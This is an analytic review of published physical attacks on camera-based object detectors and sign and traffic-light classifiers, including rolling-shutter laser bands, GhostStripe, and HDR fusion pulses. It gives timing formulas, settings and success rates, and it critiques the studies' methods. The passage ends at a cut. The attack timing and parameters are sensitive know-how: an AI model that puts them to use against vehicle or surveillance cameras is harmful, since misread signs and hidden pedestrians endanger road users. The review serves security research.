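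Several flashes during one picture make several bands. Thirty flashes per picture give 15 visible bands on the Axis camera, since half of its rows never appear. The bands stay still only if the flash rate is an exact multiple of the picture rate, but small errors in the camera's clock hardly matter. If a camera rated at 30 pictures a second actually takes 30.0025, the bands drift by only a couple of rows each second.

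### How the detection study worked

Köhler and colleagues first tried the attack on seven rolling-shutter cameras, ranging from cheap home cameras to a semi-professional surveillance camera and a phone. They pointed each one at a printed picture of a busy junction and took photographs with and without the laser. Stripes appeared in the images from all seven, but not in those from a global-shutter camera. The effect is evidently common, but these photographs only illustrate it, and the figures for how many objects the attack hides come from simulation.

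The simulation used real recordings of the bands. With the Axis camera in near darkness, Köhler and colleagues set the laser to flash slightly out of step with the camera, so that the bands drifted through every position in the picture. They then removed everything but the laser light from the recordings. Outdoors, the camera had set its exposure to 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 on a cloudy one, so they recorded bands across that range.

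Next, they laid the recorded bands over every tenth frame of 50 driving videos from BDD100K and 25 surveillance videos from VIRAT, both public collections. For each combination of exposure, flash rate and flash length, they picked ten recorded patterns at random, which produced about 7 million altered frames.

Köhler and colleagues then ran two object detectors on the frames, Faster R-CNN and SSD, which is faster but less accurate. They compared the boxes each detector drew on the altered frame with those it had drawn on the clean frame. They counted an object as hidden if no box in the altered frame overlapped its original box with an intersection over union above 0.5. An object could therefore count as hidden even if the detector found it but drew a badly fitting box. Longer flashes mainly hid more objects and made little difference to the number of false objects detected.

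Recorded bands have realistic soft edges and uneven brightness because they come from a real lens and sensor, but they can't change in response to a new scene. Köhler and colleagues say they did not explicitly model automatic exposure or autofocus, which might respond to the laser and change the bands. The 7 million frames also come from only 75 videos and one camera's bands, so the results cover the range of flash settings better than the variety of streets and cameras.

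### How many objects disappeared

Köhler and colleagues give several maximum figures, which apply under different conditions.

| Objects hidden | Detector | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | Faster R-CNN | 30 flashes per picture, 200-microsecond exposure |
| 82% | SSD | 30 flashes per picture, 200-microsecond exposure |
| Up to 65% | Faster R-CNN | As above, with each flash lasting 533 microseconds |
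| Up to 90% | SSD | As above, with each flash lasting 533 microseconds |
| Up to 75% | SSD | Given in the summary and conclusion without settings |

The paper gives no flash length for the first two figures, which may be averages over several lengths. The 75% is harder to match to test conditions because it is lower than both of the other SSD figures. The 90% is the attack's highest result against the weaker detector, with the longest flashes and exposure in the study. For a system that uses the more accurate detector, 51% to 65% is the better guide, but only for a cloudy day.

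These percentages are calculated frame by frame, so they don't show how long an object stayed hidden. An object that disappears from one frame may reappear in the next, when the bands have moved, and software that tracks objects over time could keep track of it through a short disappearance. If the bands stay still, the same part of the picture is affected in every frame. However, Köhler and colleagues also ran the attack in a driving simulator, where the car braked late.

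### Why many thin bands hide more than one thick one

The study compared 1, 10, 20 and 30 flashes per picture, with the laser on for the same total time in each case. The more flashes there were, the more objects they hid.

Geometry explains part of this. Suppose the laser is on 40% of the time and a pedestrian is 54 rows tall, or 5% of the picture's height. One flash per picture makes a band about 875 rows thick that can fall anywhere in the Axis camera's 2,160 rows, so it touches the pedestrian in about 43% of pictures. With 30 flashes, each band is about 40 rows thick and the gaps between bands are about 32 rows, so at least one band always falls on the pedestrian.

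Most of these pedestrians are only partly covered, but thin bands still help the attacker because detectors often fail on partly covered objects. Detectors rely heavily on fine detail such as edges, and 15 bands break up the outlines of objects and add about 30 false edges. A thick band or an overall tint leaves more of this detail intact. Köhler and colleagues found that thin bands were especially harmful to the detection of small objects.

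The comparison isn't quite even. Köhler and colleagues' own formula adds about tₑ/tᵣ rows to each band, although they say that the laser covers the same area of the picture at every flash rate. At an exposure of 200 microseconds, the 15 thin bands touch about 55% of the visible rows and the thick band about 40% on average, so some of the thin bands' advantage may come from covering more of the picture. At 32 microseconds the figures are about 42% and 40%, so the comparison is much fairer.

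### Too bright or too dim

The attacker doesn't control the exposure time, which affects both the brightness and the width of the bands. In bright surroundings the camera shortens its exposure, so each picture collects about the same amount of ordinary light but less light from the laser, which stays equally bright. During a 533-microsecond flash, a fully lit row collects laser light for 200 microseconds on the cloudy day but only 32 on the sunny one, making the laser about six times weaker relative to the daylight in the picture. Fewer objects disappeared at the shorter exposure. A more powerful laser could make up for this.

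In dim surroundings the exposure time gets longer, and the bands widen until they overlap. The table applies the row formula to the Axis camera with 30 flashes per picture, each lasting 533 microseconds. The bands then start 72 rows apart.

| Exposure | Rows each flash touches | Clear rows between bands | Longest time a row collects laser light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 µs (sunny day) | About 31 | About 41 | 32 µs |
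| 200 µs (cloudy day) | About 40 | About 32 | 200 µs |
| 625 µs (sunset) | About 63 | About 9 | 533 µs |
| 1,333 µs | About 101 | None | 533 µs |

The sunset value comes from the estimate described above. The Axis camera needs 0.25 lux-seconds of light (lux measures how brightly a place is lit), and Köhler and colleagues put the light at sunset at about 400 lux. Dividing 0.25 by 400 gives 0.000625 seconds, or 625 microseconds.

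An exposure of 1,333 microseconds equals the time from the start of one flash to the start of the next. Every row then collects exactly one flash's worth of laser light, and the stripes turn into an even haze. The Axis camera would reach this exposure at about 190 lux. An attacker could switch to fewer, longer flashes, but would lose the thin bands that do the most damage.

Köhler and colleagues ran the detectors only at exposures between 32 and 200 microseconds, and within that range longer exposures helped the attack. They describe the loss of fine bands in dim light as a limitation caused by how the sensor works, but did not measure how quickly the hiding rate falls.

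### Can the laser stay invisible?

The bands change the picture much less than blinding does, by common measures of image similarity. But someone near the camera might see the laser. Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, worked out when a person would not notice it.

The attack relies on the eye averaging rapid flashes. If the laser is on for a fraction D of the time (its duty cycle), the eye perceives roughly D times its full brightness. But the camera rows collecting light during a flash receive it at full strength. A very bright laser that is rarely on can therefore saturate those rows and still look faint or invisible to a person.

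To find the limit, Stein and Stern compare the laser's apparent brightness L with the brightness of the background L_b. The contrast is

C = (L − L_b) / L_b

and they take a contrast of about 1 as enough for a person to recognise a small source, which means that the laser has to look twice as bright as its surroundings. L is proportional to the duty cycle and to g(θ), which describes how much light from a source at an angle θ scatters inside the eye. Setting C to its threshold and solving for D gives the largest duty cycle that stays hidden:

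D = L_b^(1−T) · (C + 1) / (e · 683 · V · S · g(θ))

Here e is the strength of the light at the sensor while the laser is on, V is the eye's sensitivity to the laser's colour, 683 converts physical power into visible brightness, and S and T are constants that describe how the scattering changes with the background.

g falls steeply as the angle θ grows. For a 25-year-old, ignoring the small effect of eye colour, it drops from about 0.31 at 5 degrees to 0.07 at 10 degrees, so the attacker can keep the laser on more than four times as long at 10 degrees as at 5 without being noticed. Stein and Stern calculate that a duty cycle of 0.5% stays invisible beyond 10 degrees against any background. Köhler and colleagues, who did not try to hide the laser, kept it on for up to 40% of the time.

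Stein and Stern then had to fool a network with very few flashes. They attacked ResNet-50, the same ImageNet classifier used in the lens-sticker attack, in the white-box setting. They searched by computer for a sequence of flashes that would increase the classifier's error, with a penalty for each extra flash. Like Sayles and colleagues, they used expectation over transformation, averaging over all possible starting times, so this attack doesn't depend on timing either. In simulation, four flashes fooled the classifier in 90% of attempts on various objects.

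In the physical test, the laser sat beside a coffee mug and pointed at a laptop camera. Four one-microsecond flashes per picture made the classifier mislabel the mug in 85% of 254 pictures. The laser was on about 0.012% of the time, so its light should be invisible to anyone more than 5 degrees off the camera's axis. Flashes of 70 microseconds raised the success rate to about 98% but widened the zone where the light could be visible to 15 degrees off the axis.

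By the row formula, the longer flashes widen each 37-row band by only two or three rows, so the extra light in each band probably explains most of the improvement.

The test took place with no ambient light. A later journal version, *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, justifies this on the grounds that the laser is hardest to hide in the dark. But darkness also makes the attack easier, because the laser doesn't have to overpower daylight. A mug in a dark room may be hard to recognise even without the laser, and neither version reports the classifier's accuracy with the laser off, so the 85% may include errors that the laser did not cause.

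Stein and Stern also only calculated that the laser would be invisible, and they report no test in which people looked for it. Their model covers observers at a fixed angle, but a passer-by could walk through the visible zone.

### Newer cameras and detectors

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *L-HAWK*, put laser stripes into pictures from a dashcam, a webcam, a depth camera and a phone, and tested YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. All four cameras recorded the stripes, though the same laser produced much brighter ones on the phone. However, the stripes are used to activate a printed patch that is meant to stay harmless until laser light falls on it. With everything stationary, the stripes and patch together worked in 87.7% of frames on average, counting only the best run of 150 frames in each video of about 300. This figure doesn't measure how many objects the stripes would have hidden on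 their own.

In their measurements of the stripe itself, the angle of the beam mattered more than its distance. Averaged over several laser strengths, success fell only from 69.9% at 10 metres to 63.3% at 30 metres. It fell from 87.2% with the beam at 15 degrees to 35.2% at 45 degrees, because less of the light reached the sensor. An attacker standing well off to one side would presumably have the same difficulty with plain bands.

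Liu and colleagues also varied the surrounding light from 2,237 lux down to 119. Stop signs carrying the patch went undetected in 98.7% of frames on average across that range, again counting the best runs. The Axis camera's thin bands would already have merged at 119 lux, but a stripe wide enough to cover a whole patch doesn't need a very short exposure.

Light scatters inside the lens in patterns that depend on the camera and the angle of the beam, and the random noise that earlier simulations added looks quite different. When Liu and colleagues designed their patches with scattering measured from real pictures, the average success rate in digital tests rose from 41.8% to 94.4%. This result supports using recorded bands in simulations.

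The attack by Köhler and colleagues has been described as random blocking, unlike the one in *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which used coloured laser light to disrupt traffic light recognition. Random blocking may make a security camera unreliable, but it won't reliably hide a particular stop sign.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to the cameras built into cars. Kühr and colleagues criticise research in this field for relying on simulations and on unrealistic hardware such as phones. Car cameras often use different colour filters, including clear ones that let in more light, and many merge several exposures into one picture. A band might then appear in one exposure but not the next, which the row formula doesn't cover. The detectors tested are also dated, the newest being YOLOv5, from 2020.

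## Can the false stripes be held on one sign or traffic light as a car moves?

The stripes can be held on a sign or light at low speed, though not in every frame. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, kept coloured stripes on a stop sign while a car drove towards it, and a classifier labelled it a priority road sign in 83% of frames on average. That version of the attack needed a sensor clipped to the car's camera cable. Without it, the most common wrong label appeared in only about half of the frames. Yan and colleagues used a laser to lay a coloured band over a traffic light, and changed the recognised colour in 28% of trials when aiming by hand from the roadside.

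Steady errors matter more than scattered ones because driving software may combine several frames before it acts. Apollo, an open self-driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, uses a 1.5-second window (45 frames at 30 frames per second) to decide what a traffic light shows.

### Why the stripes slide

The stripes slide partly because the lamp and the camera run on separate clocks. A rolling-shutter camera with N rows takes

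t_cap = N · tᵣ + tₑ

to capture one frame, where tᵣ is the row readout time and tₑ the exposure time. The next frame starts a time T after the first, and T is usually a little longer than t_cap. Sayles and colleagues designed a light signal that fills one capture and then repeats. If it repeats without a pause, each repetition starts T − t_cap too early for the next frame.

A camera with 1,000 rows, a row readout time of 30 microseconds and an exposure of 1 millisecond captures a frame in 31 milliseconds, but at 30 frames per second it starts a new frame only every 33.3 milliseconds. The signal therefore runs 2.3 milliseconds further ahead with each frame. The camera reads 78 rows in that time, so the stripes climb 78 rows per frame and pass through the whole picture in less than half a second.

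A pause of T − t_cap after each repetition stops the stripes from climbing if the attacker knows the camera's true frame rate. Yan and colleagues list one phone camera at 30.012 frames per second. With a lamp set for exactly 30, the stripes would drift by about 1.2% of the picture's height every second.

Even a perfectly matched lamp only keeps the stripes still, at a height the attacker can't choose.

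The sign also moves through the picture as the car approaches. On a flat road with a level camera, a sign of height H at distance Z covers

n = f · H / Z

rows, and its top edge is at row

y = N/2 − f · (Y + H/2) / Z

where f is the focal length measured in rows and Y is the height of the sign's centre above the camera. Suppose f is 4,000 rows, the sign is 0.75 metres tall and its centre is 1 metre above the camera. At 30 metres the sign covers 100 rows, starting at row 317. At 15 metres it covers 200 rows, starting at row 133. Stripes that stayed still in the picture would slide down the sign and cover less and less of it.

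### The two versions of GhostStripe

Guo and colleagues call their attack GhostStripe and first described it in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. A lamp near the sign lights it with flickering colours, and a range finder at the roadside measures how far away the car is. From that distance, the two formulas give the rows that the sign will cover. The system then divides each frame into a wait of (y − 1) · tᵣ, a stripe signal lasting n · tᵣ + tₑ, and the time left over. For the camera in the example, the timing changes like this:

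| Distance to the sign | Wait | Stripe signal | Time left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 9.5 ms | 4.0 ms | 19.9 ms |
| 15 m | 4.0 ms | 7.0 ms | 22.4 ms |

Designing a new signal for every frame would take too long, so Guo and colleagues designed one in advance for the smallest sign the detector can find, and stretched it as the sign grew in the camera's image.

GhostStripe1 needs no access to the car. It matches the camera's frame rate and follows the sign's changing size, but the attacker doesn't know when each frame starts. The lamp therefore repeats the stripe signal throughout each frame period, so that some stripes fall on the sign whenever the frame starts. This also avoids a visible on-off flicker at the frame rate. Guo and colleagues did not test whether people notice the light, but they suggest studying this later.

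GhostStripe2 uses a sensor around the camera's power cable to detect when each frame starts. The camera draws slightly more current at certain moments in each frame, which creates magnetic pulses that the sensor picks up and reports to the lamp by radio. Someone has to fit the sensor, and Guo and colleagues imagine a dishonest mechanic doing so during a service. The gap between the pulses and the start of the frame is consistent. After measuring it on one camera, the researchers could place a bright band in the image from another camera of the same model to within 6 rows of the intended position, out of 1,088. With a second model, the largest error was 3 rows.

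### How the stripes are chosen

The search for a signal is nearly the same as that of Sayles and colleagues, and also averages over random shifts of the stripes. It uses pictures of only the sign, because the classifier receives only the part of the frame that a detector has cropped.

The stripes can be out of place by up to the full height of the sign in GhostStripe1, but by at most a tenth of its height in either direction in GhostStripe2. The narrower range makes the search much easier. In simulation, GhostStripe2 caused the stop sign to be classified as a priority road sign every time, while GhostStripe1 produced some wrong label in 87.2% of cases.

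Those results are for the white-box setting. Guo and colleagues also designed signals using only the classifier's labels and confidence scores. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the signal and uses it to pick the next signal to try. The method works with only about 30 adjustable numbers at most, so they limited the pattern to between five and ten equal stripes, each with a red, a green and a blue value.

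### Results on a real road

Guo and colleagues mounted a camera behind the windscreen of a car and drove towards a stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour, in daytime under partly cloudy skies. The camera is the default main camera in Apollo's reference design, and the whole sign was in view from 32 metres to 10 metres away. A detector located the sign, and a small classifier trained on German road signs then labelled it. With the attack off, the classifier labelled every frame from the test sites correctly, so the errors below come from the attack light.

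The researchers counted how often the classifier was wrong and how often it gave one particular wrong label. For GhostStripe2, that was the label they had chosen, and for the untargeted attacks, it was the most frequent wrong label in each run. They also calculated the entropy of the labels in each 1.5-second window, which is zero when every frame gets the same label and rises as the labels vary.

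| Attack (white-box where applicable) | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the one wrong label | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost none | Almost none | Not stated |
| Designed stripes, no timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% | 2.55 |
| GhostStripe2 without tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% | 0.50 |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | About 50% | Slightly above GhostStripe2 |
| GhostStripe2 | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% | At most 1.28 in any run |

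The second row is Sayles and colleagues' method, in which the stripes roll through the picture. The stripes fooled the classifier in about half of the frames, but the wrong label kept changing. The third row shows how much the tracking contributes. A run of correct labels also has low entropy, so the low entropy in this row doesn't indicate a steady error.

The success rate of up to 94% of frames given in the work's summary comes from GhostStripe1's best run. GhostStripe2's best run reached 97%. But in 65% of GhostStripe1's runs, the most common wrong label appeared in less than 56.6% of frames, GhostStripe2's worst result. Small timing errors change GhostStripe1's label because the search never required neighbouring offsets to produce the same one. A fixed offset also becomes a smaller fraction of the sign as the sign grows in the image, which may be another reason the label changes during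 the approach.

The black-box signals did about as well on the road. GhostStripe2 produced the attacker's chosen label in 82.4% of frames, and GhostStripe1 caused some error in 73.4%.

### Distance, speed and light

GhostStripe2 was weakest when the sign first came into view, causing an error in 77.6% of frames and the error the attacker chose in 46.7%. Within 25 metres, these figures stayed above 97% and 80%. From far away, the lamp's light is fainter and the sign covers fewer rows of the image, which leaves less room for stripes. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, each row averages the lamp's signal over the time it takes to read 33 rows. A sign 100 rows tall can therefore hold only about three distinct stripes, and one 200 rows tall about six.

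Longer exposures blur the stripes in the same way. In a one-tenth-scale laboratory model of the road, GhostStripe2 worked at every distance tested with exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter. At 1/500 of a second it worked only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never produced the chosen label. Guo and colleagues argue that driving cameras usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur, but they cite only a general photography guide for this. The attack could fail against a camera that lengthens its exposure at dusk.

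Bright surroundings weaken the attack too. The laboratory tests covered light levels up to about 15,000 lux. Direct sunlight usually exceeds 100,000 lux, and Guo and colleagues say an attacker would have to avoid it or use a much stronger lamp.

Speed made no noticeable difference at 10, 20 and 30 kilometres an hour, but those are slow speeds for a road with priority signs. In the earlier example, with the car 15 metres away and travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, the sign's top edge moves about 7 rows per frame. At 90 kilometres an hour it moves about 20 rows, a tenth of the sign's height. A one-frame delay anywhere in the system would then misplace the stripes by the most that GhostStripe2's signals can tolerate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that higher speeds would require a faster system.

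The attack's success also depends on the sign. With the car parked 16 metres away, GhostStripe2 could make both a stop sign and a 30-kilometre-an-hour limit register as an 80-kilometre-an-hour limit in every frame. The "yield" sign was much harder to attack. GhostStripe1 caused errors in 54.8% of frames with a white-box signal and in none with a black-box one. Stripes change the colours inside a sign's outline but not the outline itself, and the yield sign was probably harder because no other sign in the collection is an upside-down triangle.

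### What the journal version adds

The 2025 version tests several conditions that an attacker would probably face. In one test, Guo and colleagues gave the striped pictures from the road to a second classifier, which they had not used to design the attack, and both versions of the attack became weaker. GhostStripe2 weakened more because its signal is designed to produce one label on one network, while GhostStripe1 needs only to cause an error of any kind.

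They also compared a matt stop sign with a reflective one. In dim light the attack worked equally well on both. In brighter light its success fell faster with distance on the reflective sign, perhaps because a reflective sign sends less of the lamp's light towards a distant camera. Many real road signs are reflective to make them visible in headlights at night, so results from a matt sign may overstate how well the attack works on them.

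A second camera was also vulnerable, and longer lenses made it more so because they make the sign cover more rows. A wide-angle camera on the same car might therefore still record a readable sign.

The researchers also tested whether a car could detect the attack from unstable labels alone. They set an alarm to go off when the entropy in any window passed a threshold. At a threshold that would cause false alarms less than 0.2% of the time, the alarm missed 73.3% of GhostStripe2 runs and 55.6% of GhostStripe1 runs. At a stricter threshold, with about 5% false alarms, it missed 30.3% of GhostStripe2 runs. The alarm caught almost all runs in which the stripes had no timing control.

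In the road tests, the stripes had almost no effect on the detector that locates the sign. The journal version tests a signal designed to hide the sign from the YOLOv5 detector, but only in simulation. This signal was less effective than the attack on the classifier and needed shorter exposures and distances.

### Why a coloured band can change a traffic light

A stop sign has a distinctive shape and lettering, whereas the lamps of a traffic light differ only in colour and position. One uniform tint may therefore be enough to change the reading, with no need for a pattern of stripes. A laser is well suited to this because it has a single pure colour, which the sensor's colour filters pass mostly to one kind of pixel. Yan and colleagues model the effect on each colour channel as

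X′ = min(X + I · q, 255)

where X is the original value, I is the strength of the laser and q is the sensor's sensitivity to the laser's colour in that channel.

The formula only adds light. Suppose a red laser adds 180 to the red channel, 20 to the green and 10 to the blue. A lit green lamp with the values (40, 220, 120) becomes (220, 240, 130), which is yellowish and still high in green. The unlit red lamp above it changes from a dark (30, 30, 30) to (210, 50, 40), which is clearly red. Yan and colleagues did not examine which of these changes misleads the network.

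The software also has to keep detecting the traffic light, or it will have no colour to misread. Yan and colleagues laid bands of different heights and positions over one and measured the confidence of a detector. A band that covered the whole light hardly affected it. When the edge of the band crossed the light, the confidence dropped sharply, probably because the edge broke up the light's outline. A very tall band also harmed detection. They settled on a band one and a half times as tall as the light, which requires a pulse of

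1.5 · n / (N · F)

seconds, where n is the height of the light in rows, N the number of rows in the picture and F the number of frames per second. For a light 40 rows tall in a picture of 1,000 rows at 30 frames per second, this gives 2 milliseconds and a band of 60 rows. The formula leaves out the exposure time. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, the pulse would reach about 30 more rows, and the band would have soft edges.

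### Getting the band onto the light

One pulse per frame keeps the band still, but its vertical position in the picture depends on when the frame starts. Yan and colleagues say that nobody can predict this without feedback from the camera, and they treat it as random. In the example, a 60-row band covers a 40-row light completely only if its upper edge falls within about 20 rows out of 1,000, so a random start would succeed about 2% of the time.

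They suggest letting the band drift slowly until it crosses the light. But a band that moves 20 rows per second would cover the light completely for about one second, then take about 50 seconds to return. An approaching car may have passed the light by then. Yan and colleagues do not describe how they lined up the band with the light in their physical tests, so the success rates below may not include failures caused by bad timing.

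### Success by colour, camera and recognition system

In simulation, Yan and colleagues added bands to street photographs containing 248 red lights and 250 green ones. With the most effective of 49 brightness settings for each light, the attack made Apollo read 18% of the red lights as green and 34% of the green lights as red.

The researchers then pointed real lasers at five cameras. The traffic light's lamps were half the normal size, so the test distances of 5 to 15 metres correspond to 10 to 30 metres on a road. They gave the pictures to Apollo and to a second system, which was developed for a competition run by the dashcam company Nexar.

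| Camera | Red read as green, Apollo | Red read as green, Nexar | Green read as red, Apollo | Green read as red, Nexar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation board | 31.67% | 28.33% | 73.33% | 99.17% |
| Xiaomi dashcam | 32.47% | 14.77% | 17.24% | 64.00% |
| Hikvision dashcam | 15.38% | 1.23% | 39.13% | 21.31% |
| OPPO phone | 4.44% | 59.55% | 32.22% | 45.21% |
| OpenMV board | 17.39% | 0% | 47.37% | 100% |
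| Average | 20.27% | 20.78% | 41.86% | 65.94% |

The maximum success rates in the paper's summary, 30% for red to green and 86.25% for green to red, are averages of the two systems for the evaluation board in the first row. Yan and colleagues call this board the Tesla camera because people believe Tesla uses the same sensor, but they did not test a Tesla. The phone's average for red to green was slightly higher, at 32%.

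The text also gives an overall green-to-red rate of 44.95%, but the ten figures in the table average 53.9%. It says that green to red was easier for every camera and system, but red to green worked better on the Xiaomi dashcam with Apollo and on the phone with the Nexar system. The large differences between neighbouring cells in the table suggest that an attacker would have to test the particular combination of camera and software in advance.

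When the attack did not change the colour, it often stopped the system from detecting the light. This happened in 33% to 48% of cases on average, depending on the system and the light's true colour. A car with a map of traffic lights would register that one was missing and could slow down, so this failure is less dangerous than reading a red light as green.

### Tests on a moving car

Yan and colleagues first put the laser inside the car, where it could shine on the camera without interruption. They drove at 5 to 20 kilometres an hour with a traffic light 30 metres ahead. The recognised colour was wrong over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials, and the longest errors lasted more than a second.

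Next, a researcher stood at the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car, and followed the camera by hand through a telescope. The laser stayed on the lens in 77 of 88 trials (87.5%, although the paper prints 89.8%). Apollo read red as green in 16 of 38 trials (42%) and green as red in 9 of 50 (18%).

In the roadside test, the more dangerous error, red read as green, was more than twice as common as green read as red, whereas the green-to-red attack had worked better in the stationary tests. Yan and colleagues don't explain the reversal. They blame the lower overall success on unsteady aim, but that should affect both colours. With so few trials on one road, it is hard to say which direction would be easier in traffic. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a later paper on traffic light detectors, describes the green-to-red attack as the stronger one and does not mention the roadside result.

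### Comparing the two attacks

GhostStripe lights a stationary object, so the attacker only has to measure the car's distance. Aiming is the main difficulty with the laser because it has to hit a small moving lens, but the laser can work from farther away and does not need a lamp beside the traffic light.

| | GhostStripe1 | GhostStripe2 | Laser band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the car | None | Once, to fit a sensor | None |
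| Knowledge of the camera | Optics, frame rate and likely exposure | The same, plus the start of each frame | Frame rate, and tests on a similar camera |
| Aim | Lamp fixed on the sign | Lamp fixed on the sign | Laser must follow the lens |
| Position of the stripes | Steady, with an unknown offset | Controlled to within a few rows | Steady or drifting, with an unknown offset |
| Result with a moving car | Same wrong label in about 50% of frames | Chosen label in 83% of frames | Wrong colour in 28% of roadside trials |

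The figures in the last row can't be used to rank the attacks, because Guo and colleagues counted frames and Yan and colleagues counted whole trials. Both groups could use the recognition software to prepare their attacks. GhostStripe tailors its signal to one approaching car at a time, so the stripes would be mistimed for a second car in the next lane.

### Drones and attacks that need no timing

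*Rolling in the Deep* (Guo and Tan, 2025) applies rolling-shutter stripes to drones that judge distance with two cameras. The drone's software matches each point in one picture to the same point in the other and calculates depth from the shift between them. Stripes can disturb this matching, particularly when the two sensors are slightly misaligned. The results are preliminary, but they show that a second camera does not by itself protect the drone.

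*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) avoids the timing problem when attacking traffic signs by using a spinning row of infrared lights that draws a complete picture with each turn. If the camera's exposure lasts at least one full turn, every row of the image records the whole pattern, and it hardly matters when the frame starts. If the lights turn 100 times per second, the exposure must last at least 10 milliseconds. That is five times as long as the 1/500 of a second at which GhostStripe begins to fail, so a camera that escapes one attack by changing its exposure could become vulnerable to the other.

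## Which other stages of the camera can be attacked?

An attacker can also interfere with the merging of exposures, the processing of raw sensor readings, the cable that carries those readings, and the motion sensors used to steady the picture. Domeke and colleagues pulsed a lamp at cameras that merge several exposures into one image, and one camera produced a slightly darker picture than with the lamp off. Most of these attacks work only at close range, and several of the highest success rates depend on what the researchers compared the attacked pictures with.

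### How pulsed light upsets temporal HDR fusion

Temporal HDR fusion often merges a short, a medium and a long exposure. The short one keeps detail in bright areas such as the sky, and the long one collects enough light to show dark areas. The ISP can put them on the same scale by dividing each reading by its exposure time. If the light on the scene stays constant, the three results are about equal.

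The attack by Domeke and colleagues, called FLASH (Fusion-Level Attack by Saturating HDR), uses a pulsed lamp to make those values disagree. The pulse light that reaches exposure b is

Q_b = E · ∫ p(t) dt

where E is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera, p(t) is 1 during a pulse and 0 between pulses, and the integral runs from the start to the end of that exposure. Exposures that overlap the pulses differently receive different amounts.

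Suppose the short exposure runs from 0 to 1 millisecond, the medium one from 2 to 6 and the long one from 7 to 23. The scene supplies 10 units of light per millisecond. The lamp adds 40 units per millisecond during 2-millisecond pulses that start 10 milliseconds apart. If pulses start at 8 and 18 milliseconds, both fall in the long exposure, which collects 160 units from the scene and another 160 from the lamp. Dividing the total by 16 milliseconds gives 20 units per millisecond, while the other two exposures still give 10.

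| Light | Short exposure | Medium exposure | Long exposure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pulses at 8 and 18 ms | 10 | 10 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Pulses at 3 and 13 ms | 10 | 30 | 15 | 18.3 |
| Steady lamp, same average output | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The third row shows why the attacker doesn't need to know when the camera starts. Pulses that arrive 5 milliseconds earlier hit different exposures, but the values still don't match. The long exposure is the easiest to hit because, in this example, it always catches a pulse, while the short one catches any pulse light for only 30% of possible starting times. A steady lamp brightens all three exposures equally, so fusion merges consistent values.

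### Why adding light can darken the picture

Domeke and colleagues describe three ways in which fusion could turn extra light into a darker image. In the first, the ISP estimates the scene's brightness as a weighted average of the exposures. If a pulse raises the value from exposure k by E_f, the estimate rises by

(w_k / Σ w_j) · E_f

where w_k is the weight of that exposure and the sum covers all of them. With equal weights and a rise of 10, this gives the 3.3 units in the second row of the table. The ISP then compresses the brightness range as if the whole scene were brighter, which can push the rest of the picture towards black. But a steady lamp also raises the estimate, so this alone doesn't explain why pulses and steady light had such different effects on some cameras.

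Saturation is a more convincing explanation. In a dark corner that supplies only 0.2 units per millisecond, the short exposure collects 0.2 units, the medium one 0.8 and the long one 3.2, so fusion should rely mostly on the long one. If the pulse saturates the long exposure, many fusion methods ignore it and use the other two. Their 0.8 units or less may be hard to distinguish from sensor noise, so the corner comes out dark.

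Some cameras skip the brightness estimate and blend the exposures directly. They give each pixel a weight by multiplying scores for its contrast, its colour saturation and how well exposed it is. A pulse that turns a pixel nearly white brings the last score, and therefore the weight, close to zero, so the darker exposures dominate the result.

Nobody outside the manufacturers can check which of these happens in a commercial camera, because the separate exposures and the fusion method are hidden, so Domeke and colleagues could compare only the finished pictures. They don't expect FLASH to carry over directly to single-shot HDR sensors, which record bright and dark detail at once.

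### What happened on real cameras

They tested eight camera platforms. Seven filmed a board indoors in dim light, with the lamp pointing straight at the camera from 2 metres away. They tested the eighth, a driver-assistance device, separately on a parked car.

Each of the seven cameras also filmed the board with the lamp off, under steady light, and under flashes at random rates. The steady light was as bright at the camera as the pulsed lamp. A frame counted as extremely dark if it was at least 80% darker than the matching frame in the comparison video.

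| Camera | Extremely dark frames, compared with steady light | Extremely dark frames, compared with random flashes | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Some frames nearly black |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Some dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (HDR off) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter picture |
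| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than under steady light |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |

The headline figures of 50.0% and 33.7% need careful interpretation because the comparison pictures were brightly lit. On the Wyze camera, the median pixel brightness was 11.2 with the lamp off and 68.2 under steady light. The scene with the lamp off was therefore 84% darker than the comparison, so even a frame that the lamp had not affected would have counted as extremely dark. Under FLASH the median was 9.0, only about 20% darker than with the lamp off.

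The iPhone's median frame was more than three times as bright as under steady light, even though half of its frames were extremely dark. Some of the dark frames may have caught little or no light from the pulses.

The Wyze camera also turns on a spotlight or infrared lamp when visibility is poor. FLASH triggered this response in all 10 trials, while steady light and random flashes never did in 10 trials each. This is good evidence that the timing of the pulses matters. Domeke and colleagues don't say how often the camera responded in the same dim room with the attack lamp off, which would show whether FLASH caused the response or just failed to prevent it.

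The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera took single exposures, so its frames could show whether the darkening came from HDR fusion. Few were extremely dark, but 27.0% had lost at least half their brightness compared with steady light, and 30.3% had compared with random flashes. Pulsed light can therefore darken pictures without fusion, perhaps through automatic exposure, and only the most severe darkening points to HDR.

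### Distance, aim and surrounding light

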